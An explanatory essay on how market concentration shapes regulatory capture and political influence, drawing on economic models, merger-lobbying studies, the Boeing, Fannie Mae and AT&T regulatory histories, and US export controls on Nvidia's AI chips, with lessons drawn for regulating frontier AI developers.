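Political favours can also change how many firms there are, which in turn changes who can obtain favours. In *Market Competition and Political Influence*, Callander, Foarta and Sugaya (2022) model this loop with one policymaker and two firms, a leader and a follower with worse technology.

In each period, the leader first decides whether to pay for an improvement in its technology. The policymaker then decides whether to impose a minimum technical standard that only the leader can meet. If it does, the follower has to leave the market for that period and learns nothing. If it doesn't, the firms compete, and the follower catches up by one step at no cost. The protection is worth the difference between the leader's profit as a monopoly and its profit with a competitor, and the leader pays the policymaker a fixed share of that amount.

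A small lead in technology lets the leader obtain protection, and protection lets it extend the lead. But a technological lead and protection can substitute for each other. Suppose the leader would earn 100 per period with protection and 60 without it, and the policymaker receives a quarter of the difference, or 10. If the leader's technology then improves so that it would earn 110 with protection and 100 without it, the policymaker's share falls to 2.5. The policymaker therefore loses if the leader gets so far ahead that it no longer needs protection, which is what the leader would like.

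The policymaker may therefore let the follower back into the market to keep the leader dependent. Suppose protecting the leader in every period would bring the policymaker 6 a period. Allowing competition for one period would bring nothing in that period but 8 in each later one, because the follower would be a more serious threat. If the policymaker values each period at 90% of the one before, the first plan is worth 60 in total and the second 72, so the policymaker allows competition.

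This limits the loop but doesn't help the public, because the leader foresees that further investment would end its protection and stops investing early. The market settles into a protected monopoly whose technology stops advancing, often at a lower level than if the policymaker had promised permanent protection. The leader stops even earlier when the policymaker is more secure in office and so cares more about future payments.

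The outcome is better if a long period of exclusion would make the follower give up for good. The policymaker then has to let the follower compete now and then to keep it in business, and the leader invests more in those periods. Technology advances further, until the follower eventually leaves and the leader no longer needs protection. An outsider might think the leader had won entirely through better technology.

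In an earlier discussion paper, Foarta, Callander and Sugaya (2021) compared the model with the history of the American telephone company AT&T. After its key patents expired in 1893 and 1894, AT&T bought so many competitors that the government threatened an antitrust case. The 1913 settlement let AT&T and the remaining independent companies exchange customers until each had a local monopoly supervised by regulators. AT&T then invested too little, and by the 1970s networks in New York and other large cities had failed repeatedly. AT&T wanted to be the only mobile phone provider in each area, but the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decided to have two. Foarta and colleagues do not claim that this history followed the model step by step.

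The model is simplified, with a single policymaker who cares only about payments. Its most useful prediction for AI is that protection is worth most to a leader whose competitors are close behind. The five largest American developers are fairly similar in size, and downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only months, so a barrier to competitors, such as a safety standard that only the leader can pass, would be valuable to whoever is ahead. ASML, by contrast, has no competitor in EUV machines to exclude, so officials have little protection to offer it, although they can still restrict its exports.

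### When politicians capture the firms

Politicians can also gain influence over firms, the reverse of regulatory capture. Ducci and Miller argue in *Competition and Political Power* that large firms are easier for politicians to capture than small ones, and that this may threaten democracy more than the firms' own lobbying does.

Ducci and Miller's argument depends on a difference between lobbying and political pressure. Small firms can pool their money in a trade association and lobby almost as effectively as large ones, but a politician who wants favours from an industry, such as donations or friendly news coverage, has to pressure each firm separately. If the effort needed to capture a firm rises with the square root of its size, because frightening one chief executive takes much the same work whatever the size of the company, then capturing four firms of size 100 takes 40 units of effort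 (4 × 10), while capturing 400 firms of size 1 takes 400. They assume that capture takes less effort relative to a firm's size as firms grow, but do not measure how much less.

They warn that antitrust regulators could make matters worse, because an official who can decide whether to break up a company can also threaten it. They suggest a fixed limit on the size of merged companies, which would leave officials less discretion to abuse.

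A government that can order Nvidia or a cloud company to stop supplying a developer that breaks safety rules could use the same power to demand political favours. Concentrated hardware makes both uses easier, so the law would need to specify when officials may withhold compute and let courts review their decisions.

Politicians may also have financial reasons to leave concentrated industries alone. Pond and Lee (2025) point out in *Antitrust and corporate taxation* that less competition means larger profits, which a government can tax and which can also benefit business-friendly politicians. They expect politicians to be more lenient towards firms that provide more revenue.

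### Influence without payments

In the models above, firms mostly buy influence. Firms can also influence officials by sharing what they know, offering jobs, providing services and moving in the same social circles.

Officials who depend on a firm for information may receive only the part that suits the firm. If a developer runs ten tests of a safeguard and reports only the seven it passed, the report's conclusion may be wrong even if every figure is correct. A regulator can detect the omission more easily when a competitor with opposing interests can run the same tests. When there are only a few firms and they agree, there may be nobody with the necessary expertise who has a reason to point out what is missing.

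An industry can reward officials with jobs long after a decision. Stigler suspected that legislators received much of their compensation outside politics, and thought this helped explain why many were lawyers, since companies could hire their law firms. ProMarket (2021) lists employment after politics among the rewards an industry can offer.

Officials who hope to work in the industry later may be lenient to avoid offending future employers. They may also try to impress those employers by being thorough, because companies pay well for people who understand strict rules. Concentration probably makes leniency more likely. An expert on frontier AI safety can work for only a handful of developers, so offending one closes off a larger share of the job market than it would in an industry with hundreds of firms. This effect is weaker if developers are willing to hire officials who were strict with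 their rivals.

Officials can also adopt an industry's views without hoping for any reward. The law professor James Kwak calls this "cultural capture" and traces it to shared identity, admiration for high-status people and personal relationships. An AI regulator would recruit from the same universities as the developers and talk to the same few engineers every week. Officials might then regard the developers' habits as common sense and outside critics as ignorant. To outsiders, this kind of influence looks much like legitimate persuasion.

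Large firms can also threaten to withhold a service. After Canada passed a law in 2023 requiring large platforms to pay news publishers, Meta stopped carrying news there, while Google threatened to do the same and then negotiated a deal. Such a threat works only if customers cannot easily switch, so a developer with four close competitors has less of this power than a cloud company that many developers depend on. Officials also find it hard to tell a threat from an honest statement that a rule would make a service unprofitable.

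### Remedies in theory

Stigler thought it useless to preach to regulators, and recommended rewarding them for something other than their services to the industry. For an AI regulator, this could mean higher salaries and a waiting period before staff could work for a developer. Higher salaries would cost money, and a long waiting period would discourage specialists from joining an agency that already struggles to recruit them.

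*Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort, 1999) proposes dividing the work among several regulators. In their model, a regulator may learn something damaging about a firm and agree to hide it for a reward. If two regulators each see only part of the evidence, and neither knows what the other has found, each has less to offer the firm. This makes secret deals harder to arrange and cheaper for the government to prevent.

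Suppose a developer has a 30% chance of winning over any one regulator, and either of two regulators could expose a problem alone. If the chances are independent, the developer wins over both only 9% of the time. But if both regulators hire from the same pool and rely on the same data, the chances are correlated and a second regulator helps less. Two regulators also duplicate some work, and each may assume the other is paying attention.

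Separate regulators can disagree, as they did over the American telephone industry. According to Foarta and colleagues, state regulators sided with AT&T towards the end of its monopoly, while the federal regulator, the FCC, pursued policies that favoured competition. If the states had been the only regulators, AT&T would probably have faced less pressure.

In *Tripartism: Regulatory Capture and Empowerment* (1991), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed giving public-interest groups a formal role beside the regulator and the firm. The group would see all the information the regulator has, take part in negotiations, and have the same right as the regulator to take the firm to court. A firm would then have to win over the group as well as the regulator. Because the group might also be captured, they wanted other groups to be able to compete for its place.

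American environmental law already contains part of this idea in the right to sue that the NAACP used against xAI. Full access to information would be harder to arrange in AI, because a developer's test results may contain trade secrets or instructions for making a weapon. A government could share the most sensitive material only with a few vetted experts from outside the industry. Public-interest groups also face Olson's problem, because the people who benefit from their work have little reason to pay for it. These groups would need public money or another source of funds that neither the developers nor the regulator controls.

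## What studies of mergers, lobbying and regulators have found

In the lobbying models, firms that want the same rules spend more on politics once they merge. Economists can test this prediction in the United States, where companies must report their federal lobbying spending. It is much harder to measure whether the money changes what regulators do. The best evidence on that comes from the histories of particular regulators, including those that oversaw Boeing, the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and the telephone company AT&T.

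### Lobbying before and after a merger

Cowgill and colleagues tested the prediction on about 15,000 companies that published US accounts between 1999 and 2017. They matched merger records to lobbying reports and to donations from corporate political action committees (PACs), the funds American companies use to give money to candidates.

A merged company inherits two lobbying budgets, so it will spend more than either predecessor even if the merger has no effect on lobbying. Cowgill and colleagues therefore grouped companies that would eventually merge and added up each group's spending from the start. If two companies spend $300,000 and $100,000 before they merge and $450,000 afterwards, the increase counted is $50,000. The 15,000 companies formed about 12,000 groups, most of which contained a single company that never merged with another in the data.

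They then estimated an equation of this form for every half-year, the period that the lobbying reports cover:

spending = β × (companies in the group that are still separate) + γ × (group revenue) + group effect + period effect + error

Each merger lowers the number of separate companies by one, so a β of −$69,000 means a merger raises lobbying spending by $69,000 per half-year. The revenue term controls for larger groups lobbying more. The group effect controls for permanent differences, such as those between a defence contractor and a restaurant chain, and the period effect controls for changes that affect all groups, such as elections.

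Something else, such as new competition from abroad, could still cause both mergers and lobbying. Cowgill and colleagues addressed this in two ways. In an event study, they compared each group before and after its mergers, controlling for industry trends and for the group's habits in election years. In a differential-exposure design, they used only the part of a group's merger activity that merger waves in its industries would predict. Suppose a group earns 80% of its revenue in telecommunications, where there have been 50 mergers so far, and 20% in software, where there have been 10. Its predicted exposure is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10, or 42. One company's lobbying plans are unlikely to start a merger wave across a whole industry. But a change in regulation could start one and also give companies a reason to lobby, so the design does not rule out every common cause.

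| Effect of one merger | Event study | Differential exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying per half-year | $69,000 to $74,000 more | $142,000 to $179,000 more |
| PAC donations per half-year | $3,900 to $4,500 more (uncertain) | $9,400 to $11,100 more (uncertain) |
| Chance of having started an in-house lobbying team | 1.5 percentage points higher | 6.7 to 7.3 points higher |
| Chance of having started a PAC | 1.6 to 1.7 points higher | About 4.5 points higher (uncertain) |

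The results marked "uncertain" are not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The effect on lobbying is clear under both methods, at about 15% to 35% of merging firms' average lobbying spending. In a 2025 summary, Cowgill and colleagues call the increase annual, but the paper's tables give it per half-year, so the yearly effect is twice what the summary states. The increase also tends to last, because companies that set up an in-house lobbying team lobbied in 87% of the remaining half-years.

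Large firms account for most of the effect. In the event study, a merger raised lobbying by about $66,000 per half-year among groups with above-median revenue, and by about $16,000 among smaller ones, which is not distinguishable from zero. Lobbying also rose more after mergers within one industry, by an estimated $83,000, and by about $8,400 less for each further industry involved. Both patterns would be expected if companies lobby more once they stop competing with each other.

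In a separate analysis of 60 industries, each merger was also accompanied by an extra $154,000 to $209,000 of lobbying by trade associations per half-year. Lobbying by companies, including those that had not merged, increased by $100,000 to $223,000, though only the higher estimate was statistically significant. These industry-level estimates are less precise than the company-level ones because they rest on about 2,200 observations, compared with 223,000.

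Cowgill and colleagues also checked whether companies were instead lobbying to get the merger approved, or because it had attracted hostile attention from politicians. Lobbying spending barely rose in the six months before the merger, and merged companies did not spend more time discussing political risks on calls with investors.

However, a 2023 study by McCarty and Shahshahani, cited by Cowgill and colleagues, found no strong relationship between an industry's concentration and the concentration of its lobbying. The two results are compatible because industries differ in many ways besides concentration, and comparing the same companies before and after a merger avoids most of those differences.

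### What lobbying reports leave out

The reports cover only federal lobbying and leave out state lobbying, most advertising, grants to think tanks and job offers to officials. When a company pays a trade association to lobby, the reports list the money under the association, and researchers cannot trace it back to the company. Cowgill and colleagues have underestimated the effect if merged companies also increase their unreported spending, and overestimated it if companies switch from unreported to reported methods after a merger.

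Cowgill and colleagues also did not examine which rules the companies hoped to change with the extra money, or whether they succeeded. They add that rules an industry supports can help consumers, as some safety standards may. The extra $140,000 a year is also a small sum, enough to pay for roughly one lobbyist. That may be enough to make a company's views known, but it is unlikely to decide a major law.

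The merger estimates apply only indirectly to frontier AI developers, which have grown mostly by raising money and renting compute rather than by buying each other. A merger also removes a competitor at once, whereas the developers' market shares change gradually while all of them remain rivals.

### What politically connected firms gain

Studies of firms' profits provide evidence of what political access is worth. The law limits PAC donations to a few thousand dollars per candidate in each election, so Fan and Zhou (2023), in *Market Power and Political Connections*, treated a donation of any size as a sign that a company had access to a politician.

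Companies that are already doing well may donate more, so Fan and Zhou looked for connections that companies lost by accident. When a party loses its majority in Congress, it also loses seats on every committee, and some of its junior members have to leave their committees. A company can hardly predict which members will go. If it had donated to two members of the committee that approves government spending and one has to leave, it loses half its connections there for reasons unrelated to its business.

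Fan and Zhou found that 10% more connections to members of important committees raised a company's markup, the margin between price and cost, by 0.58 percentage points. They calculated that growing connections explain 15% to 20% of the rise in average markups among donating companies between 1993 and 2014. Connected companies seem to have gained mainly by facing less competition for government contracts, so the result is weak evidence about whether regulators were more lenient. It does show that access can increase market power, whereas Cowgill and colleagues measured the effect in the other direction. Fan and Zhou point out that the public may benefit if contracts go to more productive companies.

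*Connecting to Power* (Akcigit, Baslandze and Lotti, 2023) studied Italy, where local politicians may hold private jobs while in office. It combined the employment records of Italy's private-sector workers from 1993 to 2014 with a register of about 515,000 local politicians, and called a company connected if it employed at least one of them. A 2018 draft of the paper reported that 45% of companies with more than 100 workers were connected.

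Within narrowly defined markets, the leading firms employed more politicians for their size than their competitors did, and filed fewer patents. Firms that employed politicians were also more likely to survive, and their staff and revenue grew faster, but their productivity did not. In 63% of cases, however, a firm gained its connection when someone who already worked there took office, rather than by hiring a politician.

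Close elections provide a better test. When a vote splits 51% to 49%, the result is nearly random, so companies connected to the winning side should resemble those connected to the losing side. After such elections, the companies on the winning side grew more, again without becoming more productive. This is good evidence that connections help companies grow. The link between market leadership and low innovation is weaker evidence about the effects of connections, because large companies may file fewer patents per employee for reasons unrelated to politics.

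*Connecting to power*, a research summary published by Microeconomic Insights, estimates how companies' connections to local politicians affect the Italian economy as a whole. The connections help companies get past bureaucracy, which raises output by 1.2%, but they also protect established companies from competitors, which reduces the present value of output by 3%. These figures are approximate and depend on a model. Italian local politicians control permits and licences, so the findings are more relevant to councils that approve data centres than to a national regulator that tests AI models.

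### A standard of proof for capture

A company may gain from political access without a regulator neglecting its duty. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue that commentators allege capture far more often than they show it. After the 2008 financial crisis and the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, many people concluded that the industries had captured their regulators, usually because officials and executives had been close. Carpenter and Moss compare this with a murder case in which the victim's son had argued bitterly with him days earlier. The son is a reasonable suspect, but the argument alone would not justify a conviction.

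They say that a claim of capture should include:

- a definition of the public interest that critics could show to be wrong
- evidence that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's
- evidence that the industry intended the change and acted strongly enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it

Few well-known cases meet this standard. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the commission that regulated railways, because the commission would come to see things as the railways did. Scholars have quoted his letter for decades as proof of capture, although it only predicts what the commission would do. Carpenter and Moss think the best-supported American case is the Civil Aeronautics Board's long refusal to admit new airlines, but they say nobody has fully proved that the airlines caused even that policy.

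Industry influence seems to be only part of the explanation in other famous cases. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, describe research on the Federal Radio Commission's refusal in 1927 to open more frequencies to broadcasters. Historians had blamed established stations that wanted to keep out competitors, but listeners and radio manufacturers also supported the decision. The agency that supervised offshore drilling before Deepwater Horizon was under pressure from the oil industry, but voters and legislators had also given it conflicting goals.

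Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, in which regulation still does more good than harm, from strong capture, in which it does not. Suppose a rule brings benefits of 100 and costs 40 to apply. If industry influence reduces the benefits by 30, the rule still has a net benefit of 30 and the sensible response is to repair it. If the loss exceeds 60, the public would be better off without the rule or with a new regulator. Carpenter and Moss suspect that strong capture is rare, and see courts, the press and public consultation as existing defences against it.

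Carpenter and Moss accept that the strict standard will miss some real cases, because companies seldom write down an intention to harm the public. The public interest is also hard to define. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that researchers could take it from the laws Congress has passed. That works when an agency ignores its legal duties, but not when the industry has already weakened the law.

### The FAA and Boeing

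The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, has long let manufacturers' employees do part of this work because it has too few engineers. In 2019 its acting head told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. By then about 1,500 Boeing employees acted for the FAA, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. Boeing still paid these employees, and in a 2016 company survey 39% of those who answered reported signs of undue pressure.

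The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. One crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another crashed in March 2019, killing 157, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). Both accidents involved MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. During development, Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful as originally designed. FAA staff who took part in test flights knew about the change, but the engineers responsible for certification and the officials who set pilot training told investigators they did not.

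The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but the process was flawed. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and the process did not make Boeing's delegates independent enough of the company. The FAA could legally demand any document and refuse to certify the aircraft, but it relied on Boeing to point out what was important. Boeing had a commercial reason not to, since a finding that pilots needed simulator training would have made the aircraft less attractive to airlines.

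The evidence that this was capture is mixed. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA officials who decided on training. This shows that Boeing acted to influence the decision, but also that those officials were not knowingly helping the company, since it would not have needed to deceive them if they were. Two other facts fit capture better. The House committee that investigated the crashes found that the FAA had sometimes overruled its own technical experts, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. And in October 2018, weeks before the first crash, Congress passed a law that widened delegation after Boeing and its trade association had lobbied for it.

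More staff alone might not have solved the problem. With enough engineers, the FAA could have read the assessments more closely, but it would still have needed someone outside Boeing who understood the design and had a reason to question it. Boeing is the only US manufacturer of large airliners, so the FAA had no domestic competitor to ask. Foreign regulators were the nearest substitute. China and the European Union grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did, and European officials then insisted on reviewing the repaired aircraft themselves.

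### The supervisor of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy or guarantee banks' mortgages so that banks can lend more. In 1992 Congress created the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) to supervise only these two companies. Two is the fewest firms a regulator can compare, and OFHEO's examiners had access to both companies' books.

OFHEO nevertheless missed serious problems. In 2003 Freddie Mac admitted that it had misstated its profits by about $5 billion, after a newly appointed outside auditor questioned its accounts. That admission gave OFHEO a reason to examine Fannie Mae, and with the help of hired accountants it found violations there too, which led to a $6.3 billion correction and a $400 million fine. OFHEO's budget was below $40 million a year in the early 2000s, and it needed outside help to understand the companies' complex financial contracts.

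OFHEO's limited powers were a greater weakness. The 1992 law set minimum capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses, at 2.5% of the mortgages Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac held and 0.45% of those they only guaranteed. By 2008 the two companies held roughly $1.5 trillion of mortgages and guaranteed another $3.7 trillion, so their combined minimum was about $54 billion, or 1% of the total. A bank that held the same mortgages needed 4%. In July 2008 OFHEO's director called the companies adequately capitalised, which was correct under the law. The government took control of both two months later and eventually put in about $190 billion, although the companies later paid back more than that in dividends.

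Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac come much closer than Boeing to meeting the third part of Carpenter and Moss's standard, because there is a good deal of evidence of what the companies did. Unlike bank regulators, OFHEO, their regulator, needed Congress to approve its budget every year. It reported in 2006 that during the accounting inquiry, Fannie Mae's lobbyists had pushed to have the agency investigated and its funds cut until it had a new director. In 2005 a Senate committee approved a bill for a stronger regulator. The Associated Press reported in 2008 that Freddie Mac had secretly paid a consulting firm $2 million to turn senators against the bill, and the Senate never voted on it.

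It is harder to tell how much the companies were responsible for the law's weakness. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Gary Becker, who called the regulation of the two companies "disgraceful" and a disastrous example of capture. But politicians of both parties also wanted cheap mortgages and more home ownership, and might have kept capital requirements low without any lobbying. Most bank supervisors failed to foresee how far house prices would fall. The evidence fits weak capture of Congress better than capture of OFHEO, whose staff fought Fannie Mae over its accounts and limited its growth in 2006.

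### Why AT&T lost

AT&T was much larger than either mortgage company was when Congress created OFHEO, and it had about a million employees when it agreed to break itself up in 1982. The US Justice Department had already sued in 1949 to separate AT&T from its equipment maker, Western Electric. The Defense Department supported AT&T, and the case ended in 1956 with a settlement that let it keep Western Electric but required it to license its patents and stay out of other businesses.

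The Justice Department sued again in 1974, and AT&T again had powerful supporters. Well over 100 members of Congress sponsored a bill in 1976 that would have protected its monopoly, but the bill failed. In 1981 the defence secretary asked the Justice Department to drop the case because the armed forces relied on AT&T's network. The attorney general took no part because he had been a director of an AT&T subsidiary, so William Baxter, the head of the antitrust division, made the decision, and he refused to drop the case. AT&T settled in January 1982, before the judge reached a verdict, and gave up its local telephone companies on 1 January 1984. But it kept its long-distance service, its laboratories and Western Electric, and gained permission to sell computers.

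AT&T's regulator was no stronger than OFHEO. Two former heads of the relevant bureau at the FCC testified that the commission had never been able to control AT&T effectively. But since the late 1960s the FCC had allowed other companies to sell telephone equipment and some long-distance services. One of them, MCI, knew how AT&T obstructed competitors and had every reason to tell the government, whereas AT&T had no comparable rival in 1956.

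Going to court also made the government less dependent on AT&T for information. The Justice Department could demand internal documents, and called about 100 witnesses, many from competitors and business customers. Baxter's lawyers did not have to supervise AT&T afterwards or renew a working relationship with it. The judge had a lifetime appointment, so neither AT&T nor Congress could threaten his salary as Fannie Mae's lobbyists had threatened OFHEO's budget.

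Concentration was high in all of these cases, so it cannot by itself explain why AT&T lost in 1982 while Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac kept the rules on them weak until they collapsed. Having few firms to watch did not guarantee that OFHEO or the FAA understood them. The outcome depended more on whether the government had experts who did not work for the firm, and on whether officials could act without losing their budget. AT&T's case took more than seven years, which would be a long time in an industry that changes as fast as AI.

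These are a few famous American cases, and failures are probably overrepresented because people study regulators mostly after something goes wrong. With that caution, AI developers resemble AT&T in the 1970s in having well-informed rivals, and Boeing in employing most of the people who understand their products. Rivals would be little help to a regulator on rules that all developers want to weaken, so the regulator would need to pay independent testers.

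## How chipmakers have dealt with the US government

The 1956 settlement that let AT&T keep its equipment maker also helped create the chip industry. AT&T's research arm, Bell Labs, had invented the transistor in 1947, and the settlement made the company license almost 8,000 existing patents for free. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) found that later inventors built on those patents about 17% more often, judging by citations. Most of the increase came from small and young companies. In telephone equipment, where AT&T could still keep competitors out, the free patents made no difference. A similar order would probably achieve less against TSMC today, because a competitor cannot license a foundry's production experience.

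### The 1986 agreement with Japan

By the mid-1980s American chipmakers wanted protection from Japanese competitors, which had taken most of the market for memory chips. In 1985 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that a few chip companies had founded in 1977, asked the government to act against Japan for keeping out American chips. Micron and several others filed complaints that Japanese companies were selling chips in the United States below cost.

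The US and Japanese governments signed the Semiconductor Trade Agreement in September 1986. Japanese producers agreed not to sell below a minimum price, which the US Commerce Department calculated from each company's costs. In a secret side letter, Japan recognised the American industry's hope that foreign companies would supply 20% of the Japanese market within five years, about twice their share at the time. Seven months later President Reagan decided that Japan had not kept its promises and put 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods, including laptops and power tools.

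In *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (1996), Douglas Irwin studied how US chipmakers won the 1986 trade agreement with Japan. The chipmakers were few, wanted much the same thing and lobbied through the Semiconductor Industry Association. Computer makers, which had to pay more for memory under the agreement, were slower to organise. Mancur Olson's account of large, scattered groups that struggle to organise hardly fits them, since IBM and Hewlett-Packard were larger than most chipmakers. But some computer makers also made chips and belonged to the association, so their interests were mixed.

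Memory prices rose sharply in 1988, and in 1989 the largest computer companies formed a lobbying group. When the US and Japanese governments renewed their semiconductor agreement in 1991, they dropped the minimum prices but kept the target of a 20% foreign share of Japan's chip market, a compromise the chip and computer industries had negotiated. The concentrated chip industry got the policy it wanted for about three years, until customers of similar size organised against it.

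The agreement also helped the Japanese companies it was meant to restrain. Japan's government pressed them to cut output to meet the minimum prices, and the resulting shortage raised their profits. Few American companies benefited from the higher memory prices because most, including Intel, had already stopped making memory chips.

### Sematech

The industry next asked for money. In 1987 fourteen American companies founded Sematech, a consortium for research on chip manufacturing, and the Defense Department paid about half of its budget, roughly $100 million a year, until 1996. Members paid 1% of their chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A company with $3 billion in sales therefore paid 0.5%, while one with $20 million would have paid 5%. Some owners of small chip companies complained that their taxes were funding a consortium they could not afford to join.

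Sematech's members had planned to develop manufacturing methods together, but they were reluctant to show competitors their best ones. Sematech turned instead to helping the American equipment makers that supplied all of them.

Irwin and Klenow estimated in *High-Tech R&D Subsidies* (1996) that chipmakers cut their research spending by about $300 million a year after joining Sematech, a research consortium partly funded by the US government. The drop suggests that Sematech kept its members from duplicating one another's research. It also weakens the case for the subsidy, because companies that save more than they contribute have reason to pay for the consortium themselves. The members began doing so in 1996, when they gave up federal funding.

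### Memory makers in court

The government treated memory makers much more harshly in the 2000s. From about 1999 to 2002, the largest producers fixed the prices they charged computer makers such as Dell and Apple. The Justice Department began investigating in 2002 and obtained guilty pleas and fines from four companies: $300 million from Samsung, $185 million from Hynix (now SK Hynix), $160 million from Infineon and $84 million from Elpida. Several executives went to prison. Micron also took part but paid no fine because it was the first to cooperate.

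Under the Justice Department's leniency policy, the first cartel member to confess avoids prosecution. Suppose two companies each face a $300 million fine, and prosecutors have a 30% chance of proving their case without a confession. A company that stays silent faces an expected fine of $90 million if its partner also stays silent, and $300 million if its partner confesses. A company that confesses first pays no fine. Each company therefore has to trust the other not to confess, and staying silent is worthwhile only while the cartel remains very profitable.

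Because there were few memory chip producers in this case, they could agree on prices more easily, but one confession could also expose almost the whole industry. The Justice Department did not need its own chip experts to find the evidence.

### Four years of controls on AI chips

Export controls are a more direct test of whether a government can act through an unwilling dominant supplier, because each restriction reduces Nvidia's sales. The table lists the main decisions since 2022.

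| Date | Decision | Effect on Nvidia's sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for chips that are both fast and quick to exchange data with each other | Stops the A100 and H100; Nvidia designs the A800 and H800 |
| October 2023 | Licences based on processing speed alone, in total and for the chip's size | Stops the A800 and H800; Nvidia designs the H20 |
| January 2025 | Biden's "diffusion" rule limits exports to most countries | None, because Trump's officials withdraw it in May before it applies |
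| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | Stops the H20 |
| July and August 2025 | Licences for the H20 in return for 15% of revenue | Reopens sales |
| December 2025 and January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200, with 25% for the government | Permits a much faster chip |
| November 2026 | Licences for overseas data centres that rent to Chinese companies | Restricts sales to some foreign cloud companies |

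Nvidia responded to the first two rules by designing chips just inside the limits. The A800 and H800 calculated as fast as the A100 and H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. The H20 has only about 15% of the H100's total processing performance, the measure US rules rely on, but its memory is faster, so it runs trained models better than that figure suggests.

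The government could impose these rules easily because it had to deal with essentially one company. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence, and the company stopped shipping the chip to China and took a $4.5 billion charge. Officials reversed the decision just as easily. In July, S&P Global reported, Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licences. Deliveries could resume without a new law or a public consultation.

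### A share of the revenue

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from sales of Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 chips in China. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* raises two legal doubts about this agreement. The Constitution forbids federal taxes on exports, and a statute forbids the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, from charging for licences. Some former officials also objected that the government was exchanging national security decisions for money or trade concessions.

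The arrangement brought in little at first. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia reported only about $50 million in H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October 2025, 15 percent of which is about $7.5 million.

President Trump then considered allowing H200 sales to China, although some White House officials had security concerns, as The National (2025) reported. In December he approved them in return for a 25% share for the government, up from 15%. The chips come from Taiwan and pass through the United States on their way to China, so the government collects the money as an import tariff, which may avoid the ban on export taxes. An H200 has nearly seven times the total processing performance of an H20.

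A revenue share gives the government a reason to approve sales. At 25%, sales of $1 billion would bring in $250 million, more than the roughly $190 million that Congress gave the Bureau of Industry and Security in 2025. The money does not go to the officials who decide on licences, so it should not sway them directly. But the president, who appoints their superiors, can point to the revenue as a benefit of the policy. Pond and Lee's argument about tax revenue also applies here.

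By December 2026, Nvidia had stopped selling the H200 to China under licence and had told investors to expect nothing from the country, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). It still earned $2.4 billion there in its latest quarter from less advanced chips.

### The government's stake in Intel

On 7 August 2025 Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign because of past investments in Chinese companies. Tan visited the White House a few days later and kept his job. On 22 August Intel announced that the government would take about 10% of the company, 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, below the market price. The government paid the total of $8.9 billion with grants and other money it had already promised Intel.

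The government has no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It can buy another 5% of the company if Intel gives up majority ownership of its factories, which discourages Intel from leaving manufacturing.

The government's deal for Intel shares gives it some influence over a company that could become a second source of advanced AI chips. But any strict rule that officials applied to Intel's factories would impose costs on the government's own investment. A rule that pushed chip designers from TSMC towards Intel would raise the value of the government's shares, whatever the rule's merits. A Senate committee has proposed an oversight board and regular briefings for the Pentagon's stakes in companies (Williams, 2026, *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon's use of ownership stakes in private companies*). The Commerce Department holds the Intel shares, so rules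 for the Pentagon would probably not cover them.

### Nvidia's lobbying

Nvidia had little presence in Washington before the controls. According to Legis1, it used to spend about $350,000 a year on lobbying, but reported more than $1.7 million for the first half of 2025. *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings* (Pritchard, 2026) puts the total for 2025 at $4.97 million. That is about 14 times the earlier level, in a record year for technology lobbying, but it is tiny compared with the sales at stake. In its latest quarter, Nvidia earned that much from its less advanced chips in China about every four and a half hours.

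Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, helped run a lobbying effort of nearly $10.5 million to preserve the chip industry's sales to China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (1 December 2026). Teter has long sat on the board of the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) and helped direct its lobbying. Two former SIA officials said he had come to dominate the group or had co-opted it to fight stricter controls, according to Turner's (2026) summary of the CBS report in *Brian Mast*.

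The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) accounts for only part of the $10.5 million in lobbying spending. Turner reports that the SIA spent $1.8 million in 2025, the most in its history, and that Nvidia, whose lobbying staff grew from 4 people in 2022 to 34, spent nearly $5 million. These amounts add up to about $6.8 million, and Pritchard could not find the other $3.7 million in public filings. It may cover other years or other companies, but until someone explains it, the figure for Nvidia alone is safer to use.

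Nvidia's own lobbying budget was almost three times that of the industry's trade association. This fits Olson's account of how the largest member of a group ends up paying for the rest. AMD, the second-largest seller of AI chips, shared Nvidia's interest in the Chinese market, so it gave officials no opposing view. Nvidia states in its policy on public engagement that sitting on a trade association's board does not mean it agrees with the association's positions.

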